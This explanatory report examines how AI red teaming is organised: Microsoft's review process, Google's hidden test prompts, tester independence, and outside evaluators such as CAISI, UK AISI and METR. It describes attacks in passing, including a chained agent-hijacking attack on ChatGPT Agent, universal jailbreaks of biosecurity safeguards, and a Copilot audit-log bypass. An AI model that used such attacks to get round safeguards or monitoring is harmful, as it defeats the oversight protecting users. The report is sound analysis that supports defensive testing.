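| More than 100 | January to December 2025 | Operations by the AI Red Team |

By its own figures, Microsoft carried out 2,500 reviews and 100 operations, or roughly one operation for every 25 reviews. That is about 48 reviews and two operations a week. However, the periods covered by the two counts overlap by only six months, and the units differ. A review may concern a single feature, while an operation may cover several products. Microsoft variously calls the 2,500 items cases, releases, and features or products. The ratio shows that specialist time is scarce, but it doesn't show that the red team tested 4% of Microsoft's products.

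The product's developers first answer a few factual questions about it, and their answers automatically determine which requirements apply. Microsoft says this helps non-experts recognise their product's risks and keeps the requirements in proportion to the release.

Microsoft also requires a Sensitive Use review for products that could seriously affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. A system that decides who gets health care first would qualify, as would cameras that could discourage people from gathering in public. More than 30% of the cases in the year to June 2026 involved agents or similar systems that act with some autonomy. Since 2025, a separate programme has looked for risks from new abilities, such as long-term memory, that Microsoft's formal policies may not cover yet.

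Not every sensitive use gets a full operation by the red team. Microsoft reported at least four sensitive cases for each operation, and the team also has to test new models, so someone has to choose among products that the company has already marked as risky. The red team says it prefers new, high-impact technologies, but that doesn't show how it would choose between a medical chatbot and an agent that controls a user's computer.

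### What happens after a wrong rating

This system depends on correct answers to the initial questions. A developer may misunderstand a question or answer it with a launch date in mind, and the questions may not cover a new kind of ability. A correct rating can also become wrong when the product changes. The email assistant might at first only summarise messages, so its developers could truthfully answer that it takes no action for the user. If they later let it send replies and nobody repeats the questions, it keeps the rating given to the earlier, safer version.

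If Microsoft wrongly rates a product as low-risk, the product's own team would still run basic tests. But the product could reach customers without any specialist having attacked it, and its developers might never think of an important attack. Microsoft says it has added quality controls to make sure its assessments suit each product, but it doesn't say how often these controls change a rating or what happens if they miss a mistake.

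A staged release can limit the damage. Microsoft gave Copilot Cowork to customers in an early access programme in March 2026 and to everyone else in June, partly to find problems in real use. After release, the company depends on monitoring and reports from outsiders. Its security response centre received over 11,000 reports in 2025 and opened full AI safety or security cases for more than 600 of them. The published figures do not show how many of these concerned products with a low rating.

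A weakness found late can create a lot of work. Outside researchers found that an attacker could use Copilot to open files without leaving the usual entry in the audit log. Microsoft had to analyse more than 90 million security logs to find out which customers the problem might have affected. It says it found no evidence of harm. Copilot is a flagship product, so a wrong rating probably wasn't the reason the weakness was missed.

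A company could measure its rating errors by having specialists attack a random sample of low-risk products, but their capacity is again a constraint. If they tested 50 such products and found nothing serious, up to about 6% of low-risk products could still have a serious weakness, at 95% confidence. That would be up to 120 out of 2,000 products. Fifty extra operations would be about half the number Microsoft's red team carried out in 2025.

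### Builders first, specialists before release

Teams can also divide the work by time. The builders test first and fix what they can, and then the specialists attack the nearly finished product. This keeps the specialists from spending their few weeks on faults an automated scan could have found, and lets them test the product with its filters and permissions in place.

MAI-Image-2 went through a similar sequence. Its developers tested the model and judged its risk to be low. Before offering it on Foundry, the team put it through Microsoft's centralised evaluations and then, evidently in response, added filters, protections against misuse, and stricter rules for pictures of children. The later tests also covered a new setting, in which other companies would build on the model, so the changes don't prove that the developers had missed something. Microsoft doesn't say whether its AI Red Team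 took part.

The drawback is that specialists arrive when the product is hardest to change. If they conclude that the email assistant should never have had permission to send messages, the company may have to rebuild or postpone the product. It will be under pressure to add a filter instead.

Specialists can avoid some of this by also taking part at the start, as Microsoft's red team did with Copilot Cowork. A short early conversation takes much less time than an operation and gives the developers a better idea of what to test. But specialists who helped choose the tests may overlook the same things as the developers, so the conversation is a poor substitute for a later attack.

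If engineers use RAMPART to turn each finding into a permanent test, the specialists don't need to check for the same weakness when the product returns for the next release, and can spend the time on something new.

### Separate tests for developing and judging a model

Google has divided the work into development evaluations, which help the model team improve a model during training, and assurance evaluations, which help the company judge the resulting model. In April 2025, after Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual model card, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the model had gone through "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before release.

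Engineers repairing a weakness need the exact request that exposed it, and need to retry it after each change. Once they have worked on the model until it passes, the test is no longer a fair measure of how the model will handle requests they haven't worked on. This is why Google's testers outside the model team were withholding their prompts in 2025.

Withholding the test prompts keeps developers from training the model on the test itself. Suppose a test contains 200 harmful requests and the model complies with 40 of them. The developers add those 40 to the training data, each with a suitable refusal. When the test is repeated, the model complies with only two, so its failure rate falls from 20% to 1%. Yet it may have learned little more than to refuse those particular wordings, and might still comply with 30 of 200 new requests. If the developers had known only that the model gave bad answers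 about, say, weapons, they would have had to improve its behaviour on the whole subject.

A team can fit a model to a test without cheating. If it trains ten versions and keeps the one with the best score, it will tend to choose a version that happens to suit the test. After many rounds, even general findings can reveal what a hidden test contains, so the testers have to keep writing new prompts.

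But secrecy makes repairs harder. A developer who hears only that the model "sometimes gives unsafe medical advice" may spend days looking for an example. The testers could hand over some prompts for repair and write new ones to replace them, but this takes more expert time. RAMPART, by contrast, gives product teams the attack itself, which works well for making sure that a repair lasts. A company would still need tests its engineers haven't seen to find out whether the product is safer in general.

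Google DeepMind (2026), which develops Gemini, gave a similar reason for secrecy when it announced a pilot with outside evaluators in August 2026. Special hardware and encryption hide the evaluators' prompts from Google and the model's internal values from the evaluators. One aim is to prevent contamination, which happens when a model is trained on test questions.

More recent Gemini model cards don't make clear whether the internal arrangement of 2025 still applies. For the evaluation approach, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* refer readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card, and *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers them to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card. All three cards give results from the development phase, so that work clearly continues.

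These published scores come from the tests developers use to improve the model. Google DeepMind says in the Flash-Lite card that the scores are from automated evaluations, not from human evaluation or red teaming. Customers who use them to compare two Gemini models are therefore relying on the kind of result that hidden prompts are supposed to check.

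## What makes a red team independent, and whether independence helps

A red team is independent to the degree that the people whose work it tests don't control its methods, management or money. A team can be much more independent in some of these ways than in others. Google's hidden prompts kept developers from controlling one part of a test, but developers can still influence a result if they decide which features the testers may attack, set the dates or control the testers' budget.

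### Technical, managerial and financial independence

These distinctions come from software engineering. IEEE (2005), an international association of engineers, set them out in an explanatory annex to IEEE 1012-2004, a standard for verification and validation. Verification checks whether software meets its requirements, and validation checks whether it does what its users need. Red teamers also look for harms that nobody thought to mention in the requirements, but both kinds of work raise the question of who controls the checkers. A newer edition of the standard also covers hardware and whole systems (IEEE, 2025).

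Technical independence means the testers took no part in building the software. They form their own understanding of the problem and of how the product is meant to solve it, and they use their own test tools. They may share a tool with the developers if a second one would cost too much, but they should first check that it doesn't hide errors. For example, if the email assistant's testers borrow the product team's AI scorer, they should first try it on answers they already know to be harmful, because if the scorer misses leaked addresses, both teams could miss the same leak.

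Managerial independence means that responsibility for the testing lies outside both the development group and the project's management. The testers choose what to test, which techniques to use, when to work and which problems to pursue. They send their findings to the developers and the project's managers at the same time, without needing the developers' approval first.

Financial independence means someone outside the development organisation controls the testing budget. Otherwise, a late project could spend that money on repairs and leave the testing unfinished.

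IEEE describes five common arrangements and rates each for all three kinds of independence.

| Arrangement | How it works | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation does the testing | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | The main contractor manages both development and testing, with a separate budget for the testers | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
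| Integrated | An organisation with its own management and money works beside the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Internal | The developer's own staff do the testing, preferably people who did not build the product | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff work beside the builders and check that they follow procedures | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

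IEEE says that regulations and other standards generally require the classical arrangement for software whose failure could kill people or cause very large social or financial losses.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a central red team and the email assistant's product team both ultimately report to the same chief executive. The red team's members are employees, as in IEEE's internal arrangement, but IEEE assumes that the development group controls the testers' budget in that arrangement, which need not be true of a central unit. If a security executive sets the budget and the product division has no say in it, the red team is financially independent of the product team but not of the chief executive, who can cut the budget and also wants the assistant to sell.

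*Verification and Validation Without Independence* (Arthur and Nance, 2000) describes this problem in software quality departments. The department and the developers ultimately report to the same manager, who has to weigh quality against cost and the delivery date. It therefore helps to identify the lowest-ranking manager in charge of both the red team and the product team. A head of email products probably has a personal stake in the launch, while a chief executive has many other products to think about. Microsoft claims only that its AI Red Team is independent of the product teams, and outsiders can't tell how senior the shared manager is without knowing which executive the red team reports to.

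An engineer might leave the email assistant's team to spend three months with the red team. If she attacks the email assistant, she has no technical independence, because she brings the assumptions she built it with. She could attack a photo editor without those assumptions. Her managerial independence depends on who decides her next promotion. If her old manager still writes her performance review and she will soon return to his team, she has a reason to go easy on her colleagues. If the product team still pays her and can call her back when it is short of staff, the red team can't rely on having her. When the target is her own product, the red team could have her explain the design while other people choose the attacks and judge the results.

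The last case is a separate team, with its own manager and budget, that may run only tests from the builders' list. IEEE treats the choice of what to test, and how, as part of managerial independence, so this team lacks that part even though it looks independent on an organisation chart. It also loses much of its technical independence, because the list reflects the builders' ideas about what could go wrong. The team can still count passes and failures honestly, which is useful if the builders might be tempted to overlook a few failures, but it is unlikely to find a problem the builders never imagined.

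### The three lines model

IEEE's definitions cover testers and builders, but not who checks the testers. Many banks and other large companies use the three lines model to divide responsibility for risk. The first line is the people who make the product, and they have to manage its risks. The second line is specialists who help them, monitor how they handle risk and challenge them when necessary. Both lines belong to management. The third line is internal audit, which examines the work of the other two and reports to the board of directors.

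In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) credit Jonas Schuett as among the first to argue that internal audit could cover organisational risks that tests of a model miss. Schuett has also applied the three lines model to AI developers. In this model, an AI company's product team is in the first line, and a central red team would normally be in the second. The red team may challenge the product team, but its head still answers to executives who want to release products.

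An internal auditor could ask whether the red team had tested the products it was supposed to test and whether anyone had softened its reports, then take the answers to the directors. She wouldn't need to repeat the team's attacks to do this. She could also commission her own red team, which might use the same attacks but would work for the board instead of management.

Gomez and colleagues find little evidence that AI developers have this kind of check across the whole company. Existing checks are mostly narrower and technical, such as outside tests of particular capabilities and information security certificates. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI may lead to broader ones. Its commitment 8 requires signatories to assign responsibility for assessing how they manage the most serious risks, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Signatories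 can choose whether an internal audit department does the work.

According to Gomez and colleagues, Schuett also identified obstacles: audits could slow releases, auditors would need very specialised technical knowledge, and real independence is hard to preserve in a fast-moving company led by its founder. The model also has a more general weakness, because the second and third lines depend heavily on information from the first. If a product team leaves an awkward feature out of its description, every later check may miss it.

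### The argument for independence

The argument that a separate team does better than the builders has four steps:

1. Builders share blind spots. The assumption that led them to create a weakness also makes it hard for them to see it.
2. Builders gain from a pass. A serious finding means more work for them and may delay their launch.
3. A separate team has less of both problems. Its members didn't make the design decisions, and nobody judges them by the launch date.
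4. A separate team will therefore find more serious weaknesses and report more of those it finds.

Besides the three premises, the conclusion requires that the separate team have enough skill, time and access, because a fresh perspective is of little use to someone who can't work out what the product does. Even a team that finds a problem may not report it.

To use invented numbers, suppose the email assistant has 100 serious weaknesses. The builders know the code well and find 60, but they play down half of those, so managers hear about 30. An independent team finds only 40 but reports 90% of them, so managers hear about 36, more than they heard from the builders. If the builders had reported 80% of their findings, managers would have heard about 48, more than from the independent team. A company that counts only the reports reaching its managers can't tell whether its testers are missing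 weaknesses or playing them down.

### What red teamers in China reported

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) provide some evidence on the premises in *Organization Matters*. They interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. They recruited the first participants through professional and social networks, then asked them to suggest others. This method, snowball sampling, is a practical way to reach people in a small and rather secretive occupation, but people tend to suggest colleagues and friends, who may share their complaints.

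The participants' average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year of red teaming experience. Ren and colleagues used the first two interviews to refine their questions. Of the other 15 participants, six worked on AI risks inside technology companies, two worked for outside red teaming firms, two had taken part in government projects, and five were university researchers. The paper reports no check of the participants' accounts against company records. The interviews are therefore useful for learning what kinds of pressure red teamers can face, but not how common each kind is, even in China.

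The study gives most support to the premise that builders gain when their product passes testing. Eleven participants described testing that began after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before public release. By then a serious finding may force the company to redo expensive work and postpone the launch. One participant helped test an app that lets customers try on clothes and make-up virtually. At first its results fell short of the standard for Apple's App Store, which put the team under a lot of pressure. She said there was a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides. An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be only the "second least compliant" in AI safety, so that regulators would leave it alone.

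There is less support for the premise that a separate team escapes these pressures. Two participants worked for outside red teaming firms, so they had not built the systems they attacked. On the fifth day of one test, one participant's boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. The other participant had tested weather forecasting software, and his team produced false disaster warnings and found a way to pause the sensors that supplied the AI. Leaders at first thought the false warnings might make good promotional material for social media, but they later became furious and ordered the team to stop the attacks.

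Both testers had technical independence, but other people could decide how hard they attacked and when they stopped. A separate employer therefore doesn't guarantee managerial independence, especially if the client is paying. The weather case also shows a gap in the argument's conclusion, because the testers found a serious flaw and the leaders heard about it, but the defenders had no way to repair it.

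A red team's rank and size also matter, though IEEE's definitions don't cover them. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers on the blue team. Another red team consisted entirely of four part-time interns. An intern who hopes for a permanent job may find it hard to tell a senior engineer that the design is unsafe, even if the engineer has no formal power over the test. The outside tester who described the government project said that red teams usually face social pressure because the defenders outnumber them. Software can partly make up for a team's small size. His team used ChatGPT to rewrite a small supply of convincing false information in many versions, and he said the red team then began to lead the exercises.

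Evidence for shared blind spots is thinner. Ren and colleagues argue that red teamers who work closely with developers become less inventive, because they learn how the developers trained the model and look for faults along the same lines. This is plausible, but the claim that they become less inventive comes from one participant, a university researcher who was not working as an internal red teamer. The study didn't measure anyone's inventiveness before and after contact with developers.

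Some testers had little room to be inventive. An outside expert working on a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor the internet. He and his colleagues wrote prompts to test whether the chatbot would repeat them. At a social media company, four testers divided a list of keywords between them and discussed only the words on it. These teams were restricted much like the team that may only use the builders' tests, although their lists came from authorities or managers.

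The expert's manager also told the testers to use their imaginations and avoid attacks already documented online, because the engineers would have fixed those. This might lead to new ideas, but the testers could also overlook an old weakness that the engineers had missed. A team with independent management would have been free to try both new and documented attacks.

### Objections to separation

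Independent testers may know less about the product. IEEE acknowledges that internal testers have access to people who know the system, and says organisations use internal testers when this knowledge matters more than objectivity. An outsider might spend a week working out how the email assistant stores its memories, when a developer could have explained it in ten minutes.

Supporters of independence can reply that testers can have full access without the builders controlling them. Internal auditors are supposed to have unrestricted access to company information and report directly to the board. Gomez and colleagues note that access to technical information improves an audit but increases the risk of a leak. Their options for managing that risk include different levels of access for different auditors, controlled "clean rooms" and time limits. They also describe a mixed arrangement in which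 an internal head of audit works with outside specialists. This answers the objection about permission better than the one about time, because somebody still has to learn the system. A tester who learns it from the developers may also pick up their assumptions.

Separation can also create hostility. Ren and colleagues cite earlier security research in which red teams graded the defenders, and the results often led to blame, distrust and low morale. Developers who expect to be humiliated may be less willing to explain their work and more likely to dispute the findings. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to work with developers to understand what could make the system fail, rather than collect clever "gotcha" moments. They favour openness about mistakes without blaming individuals.

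Politeness has a limited effect, though. The leaders in the weather case were angry about a flaw in the system's basic design, which a friendlier report would also have described. IEEE's rule that developers and managers receive findings at the same time may help a little more, because developers don't have to hear about their mistakes from an angry superior and can't hide them.

The remaining objection is that builders may stop feeling responsible. If the email assistant's engineers know that specialists will attack it next month, they may skip a tedious test, assuming someone else will run it. In principle, the three lines model addresses this by keeping the people who make the product responsible for its risks, however many specialists check their work. Microsoft similarly requires product teams to mitigate what the red team finds.

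A company could test whether engineers behave this way by checking whether its product teams find fewer weaknesses themselves after it sets up a central red team. It could also avoid the problem by giving both jobs to the same people. Two participants in Ren and colleagues' study attacked systems and also proposed repairs. This keeps responsibility in one place but gives up much of the separation that was supposed to help.

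### Testing throughout development

Ren and colleagues want red teaming to continue throughout development, mainly because of the resistance their participants described. Changes are easier to make early, and developers may find testers less threatening while everything is still open to discussion. Majumdar and colleagues also want red teamers involved from the planning stage.

Testers can start early without coming under the developers' control, although people who spend months with developers can lose their fresh view of the product. IEEE's integrated arrangement is designed for this early start. The testers work beside the developers and review unfinished work, while another organisation manages and pays them, so the arrangement reduces only their technical independence. *The Role of Independent V&V in Upstream Software Development Processes* (Easterbrook, 1996) likewise describes a role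 for independent checkers while engineers are still deciding on requirements and the overall design.

An early start may also save money. Arthur and Nance cite an estimate that independent checking adds 10% to 18% to the cost of developing software. They also cite a 1981 study by Radatz, which found that projects that introduced independent checkers at the requirements stage recovered 92% to 180% of the cost of the checking through savings elsewhere, compared with 20% to 28% for projects that waited until coding began.

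These figures are old, and Arthur and Nance use them to argue for independent checking. They also concern software with written requirements that a checker can correct before programmers start work. Nobody can write down in advance everything a language model should and shouldn't say, so early red teaming of a model may save less. It could still save a lot on the application around the model, where someone has to decide early what the email assistant may open and send.

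Some conflict remains. A tester who advised on the assistant's permissions in January may be reluctant to conclude in June that the advice was bad. The company can have different people carry out the final attack, or bring in testers from another unit, but then it needs more specialists and has to explain the product twice. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major model releases occur roughly every 110 days, which leaves little time for a second group to start from scratch.

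### Comparing independent testers with builders

Researchers could test the argument directly by giving an independent team and a product team of similar skill the same version of an AI system, with equal time and access. Judges would rate the weaknesses without knowing which team had found them, and the researchers would record both what each team found and what it told its managers.

Ren and colleagues made no such comparison, since their participants worked on different systems in different organisations. Microsoft's accounts of its AI Red Team don't include one either. The claim that independent teams find more in AI systems than the builders do therefore depends on reasoning, individual cases and experience with other software.

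A Virginia Tech experiment tested the value of independent teams on software other than frontier AI. *Reducing the Mean Time to Remove Faults Through Early Fault Detection* (1996) describes two groups that developed a system from the same requirements, only one of which had an independent verification and validation team. *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998) describes what appears to be the same study, which NASA's Langley Research Center funded to confirm or refute the claimed benefits of such teams. According to Arthur and Nance, the group with the independent team detected errors a full phase earlier in development, needed half the effort to remove them, and produced better documentation. Arthur was one of the researchers, so this is not an outside assessment.

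The result is encouraging, but independence may not be the cause. The group with the independent team had extra people looking for errors, who might have helped just as much if the developers had managed them. Arthur and Nance describe the other group inconsistently. In one passage they say it had no independent checking ("no IV&V component"), and in another they say it had checkers who were not independent. There was also only one group of each kind, so the better result could have come from better programmers.

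Both passages could be accurate if the developers in the other group checked their own work. The experiment would then be closer to a test of independence, provided both groups put similar effort into looking for errors.

NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory got a less favourable result. It used independent verification and validation on two medium-sized flight dynamics projects and compared their productivity, reliability and ease of maintenance with those of two similar past projects. *A practical experience with independent verification and validation* reports that the method neither helped the overall process nor improved the product. Four projects are too few to settle the matter. Even if both independently checked projects had done better than both of the others, chance alone would produce that ranking one time in six. The older projects may also have differed in staff or difficulty.

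Neither study provides much evidence about red teaming, where testers try to cause harm that the requirements may not cover. A company with a central red team could collect better evidence by having each product team test its own product first and give its findings to someone outside both teams. The red team would then test the same version for the same amount of time, without seeing those findings. If the two kinds of team were equally good, the red team would have only about a 1% chance of finding more serious weaknesses in at least nine of ten products.

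## Testers from outside the company

Outside testers don't work for the developer, but they need its permission to test a model before release. The developer usually also decides how much they can see and how long they have. There are four main arrangements, but terms differ between agreements, and developers rarely publish them in full.

| Arrangement | Access | Time | Payment | Confidentiality and publication |
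|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited experts | Unreleased versions, through a chat window, the product or a direct connection | Weeks or months | The developer pays, though some experts decline | Usually a non-disclosure agreement; the developer publishes a selection of findings |
| Contracted firms and evaluation groups | Early versions and sometimes the final candidate for release | Often days | Some charge the developer, others refuse its money | Negotiated; some publish their own reports |
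| Government institutes | Can include unfinished safeguards and models without refusals | Months | Public money | The developer has published most of the detail |
| Embedded evaluators | Some internal systems, documents and staff | Months | Anthropic pays Accenture; METR uses its own funds | The evaluator reports, but the developer may withhold information |

### Invited experts

OpenAI has invited outside experts to test its models since launching the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains how the company chooses and briefs them. OpenAI's staff first decide which subjects to test, because they have seen the early results and know where the model is likely to have improved. Ideally, they start each subject with a hypothesis about who might cause what harm to whom. For the email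 assistant, the hypothesis might be that a fraudster could use it to copy a stranger's bank details. OpenAI would then look for people who know how such fraud works.

The choice of experts depends on the product. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the model's ability to act on its own or seek power. For DALL-E 3, it was more concerned about misleading pictures and bias. The company may also consider the experts' age, gender, education, location and languages. Experts can suggest further subjects once they start, but if OpenAI's staff overlook a whole field, nobody in the group may know enough to suggest it.

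OpenAI also chooses which version the experts test. Testing a version without safeguards shows what the model can do, but the findings may be out of date by the time training ends. Testing a later version with safeguards shows whether attackers can get round them. Only the released product, which customers are already using, has every protection, including monitoring and action against users who break the rules.

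The briefing covers the model's known abilities and limits, its safeguards, and the subjects that matter most. In exploratory work, experts can then test whatever they like. They usually record each request with the model's answer, the kind of harm, how serious they think it is, and why. This lets OpenAI reuse the request in an automated test. While testing GPT-4o, for example, experts found that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. OpenAI used the recordings to develop safeguards and tests for this problem.

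Sherwood News' *The crash test dummies for new AI models*, apparently from late 2024, draws on interviews with four people who had tested OpenAI's models. OpenAI paid its testers, though some declined the money, and the article doesn't give the rates. OpenAI also usually asked testers to sign non-disclosure agreements covering certain details of the weaknesses they found. One person tested five or six versions of GPT-4o over three months. Most of the testers said OpenAI listened to them and fixed problems they had reported.

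Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that early access to OpenAI's models can give testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business. A tester who hopes to be invited back therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if they refuse its fee.

### Contracted firms and evaluation groups

Developers also bring in whole organisations, which may have their own test methods and software. OpenAI says it lets independent laboratories use their own methods to assess a particular ability. For GPT-5, these assessments included deception, hacking, planning laboratory work, and long tasks performed without supervision.

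Some of these organisations charge the developer. Haize Labs, which helped test GPT-4o, told Sherwood News that OpenAI had paid it and that Anthropic was also a customer. Its chief executive, Leonard Tang, said models needed a tester "totally divorced from any sort of conflict of interest". A firm that tests its own customers' models seems unlikely to meet this standard.

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, but it depends on the companies for access to unreleased models and free use of their products. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that this gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with them.

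In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said outside assessors of its o3 model had received both early versions and final release candidates. Testing the final candidate matters because a change late in training can create a weakness or make an earlier finding obsolete, but it leaves the testers very little time.

OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates what models can do in biology, five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its 2026 release. SecureBio got four and reduced the scope of its assessment, according to the disclosure that NPR read. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, says evaluators often need at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

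A short test can still be useful. VentureBeat reports that FAR.AI, a research group, spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can browse websites and carry out tasks for its user. FAR.AI found only three partial weaknesses, but criticised the design for relying so heavily on one kind of monitoring that the monitoring could become a single point of failure. FAR.AI could make that criticism without many successful attacks, but it would have needed much more than 40 hours to conclude that the product had no serious weaknesses.

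Outside testers and developers also negotiate what can be published. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public version. This let METR write its own conclusions, but readers may not see all the evidence for them.

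### Government institutes and the ChatGPT Agent case

Two government institutes test models under voluntary agreements with developers: Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and, in the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both are public bodies, so a developer can't threaten their income, but it can stop cooperating. Both institutes also have national security expertise that most private testers lack.

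CAISI's best-known work with OpenAI is its 2025 test of ChatGPT Agent. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI used early access to the product to learn how the system worked. It red teamed the system and found flaws only after OpenAI had released the product to customers.

It found two new vulnerabilities. In certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and to impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. CAISI at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined them with an attack that hijacks an AI agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. (CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes the initial doubt to OpenAI's engineers,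 but OpenAI attributes it to CAISI.)

The case illustrates why testers need more than one kind of expertise. A conventional security specialist might have dismissed the two flaws, and a specialist in attacks on AI might never have found them. CAISI's team had both kinds of expertise and used ChatGPT Agent itself to help search for flaws.

OpenAI says that CAISI reported the attacks immediately and that OpenAI fixed them within one business day. That is fast, but OpenAI doesn't say how long the flaws had been open to attack before the report or whether CAISI tried again after the fix. The one-day figure comes from OpenAI alone. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, confirms that the work took place and led to security improvements, but it refers readers to the companies' own posts for details.

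UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave it unfinished versions of the safeguards, models with certain guardrails removed, internal policies, and the reasoning of the AI models that monitor for dangerous conversations. OpenAI also turned off some protections so that the testers could examine others separately. The two teams met about once a week, and UK AISI retested safeguards after OpenAI strengthened them.

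UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. It was looking mainly for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. By OpenAI's account, the institute believed that the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end. At that point, finding an attack that defeated the whole system required sophisticated techniques and triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they found one.

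OpenAI had stopped its system from banning the accounts of UK AISI's testers. Deep access helps testers find weaknesses quickly, but a company can't use the success rate they achieve with it to estimate how often a criminal would succeed. That requires a separate test with the company's normal protections on.

Anthropic gave the institutes similar help, including access to its classifiers. CyberScoop reports that the institutes found a universal jailbreak so serious that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching them. Both governments have confirmed the collaborations, but the published details of what the testers found come from the companies.

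### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer and are supposed to have access similar to an employee's. They can examine risks that a test of the finished model would miss, such as those from the permissions an AI agent has when the developer's own staff use it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear way to escalate serious concerns.

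Anthropic announced the first such partnership that month, with the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluators would red team models, test safeguards and speak directly to employees. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

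Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for its work, though it says governments or a shared fund should pay in the long run, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. NPR found that the announcements didn't mention this possible conflict of interest.

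On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They said evaluators should not belong to a frontier AI company, have other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on their findings. Accenture does other work for Anthropic, so it appears not to meet the second condition if that work is significant. METR, which joined Anthropic's programme in October, comes closer because it uses its own money. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, have still questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

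Work has since begun, and in early November METR published an assessment of how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own model development. NPR reports that the findings worried people in the field. METR had close access to Anthropic and was evidently able to publish worrying findings about it, but one report isn't enough to tell whether Anthropic would let METR publish everything it might find.

OpenAI's pilot, announced on 16 November, has tighter limits. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception among other things, will work inside the company for four months. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, and it selects the employees Apollo may interview. If another employee approaches the assessors, they must involve OpenAI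 before any substantive conversation. Transluce, another research nonprofit, may use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. (Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

The restrictions matter because an employee with bad news may not be on the approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, and that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

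Goodfire will monitor training runs and also help OpenAI correct unwanted behaviour and improve its models. This could make the models safer, but Goodfire would then be assessing work it had helped to do.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and OpenAI's choice of partners but argues that the pilot falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. That seems right based on the published terms, but the pilot may still produce more useful evidence than a four-day test through a chat window.

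Outside testers can run short of time even when they work on site. After the Hugging Face attack in July, two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI's offices. They initially had two days and eventually got six. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, and they acknowledged in their report that these agents had significantly worse judgement than human researchers.

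### What happens when the tested company picks and pays

Outside testers are usually more independent than employees in one respect, because they didn't build the product. But a developer that chooses its testers, pays them and sets their timetable has much of the control that managerial and financial independence are meant to prevent. For example, it could stop inviting a tester who causes too much trouble.

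The best evidence on outside testers comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested different rules in a two-year experiment, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

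The sample was 473 plants in two heavily polluted regions. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to the new system, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, which was high enough to cover the cost of taking measurements.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning the plants.
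- In the second year, auditors whose reports matched these checks more closely earned more.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. Auditors also charged an average of about 24,000 rupees for work that often cost much more to do properly, which suggests that some weren't taking all the measurements.

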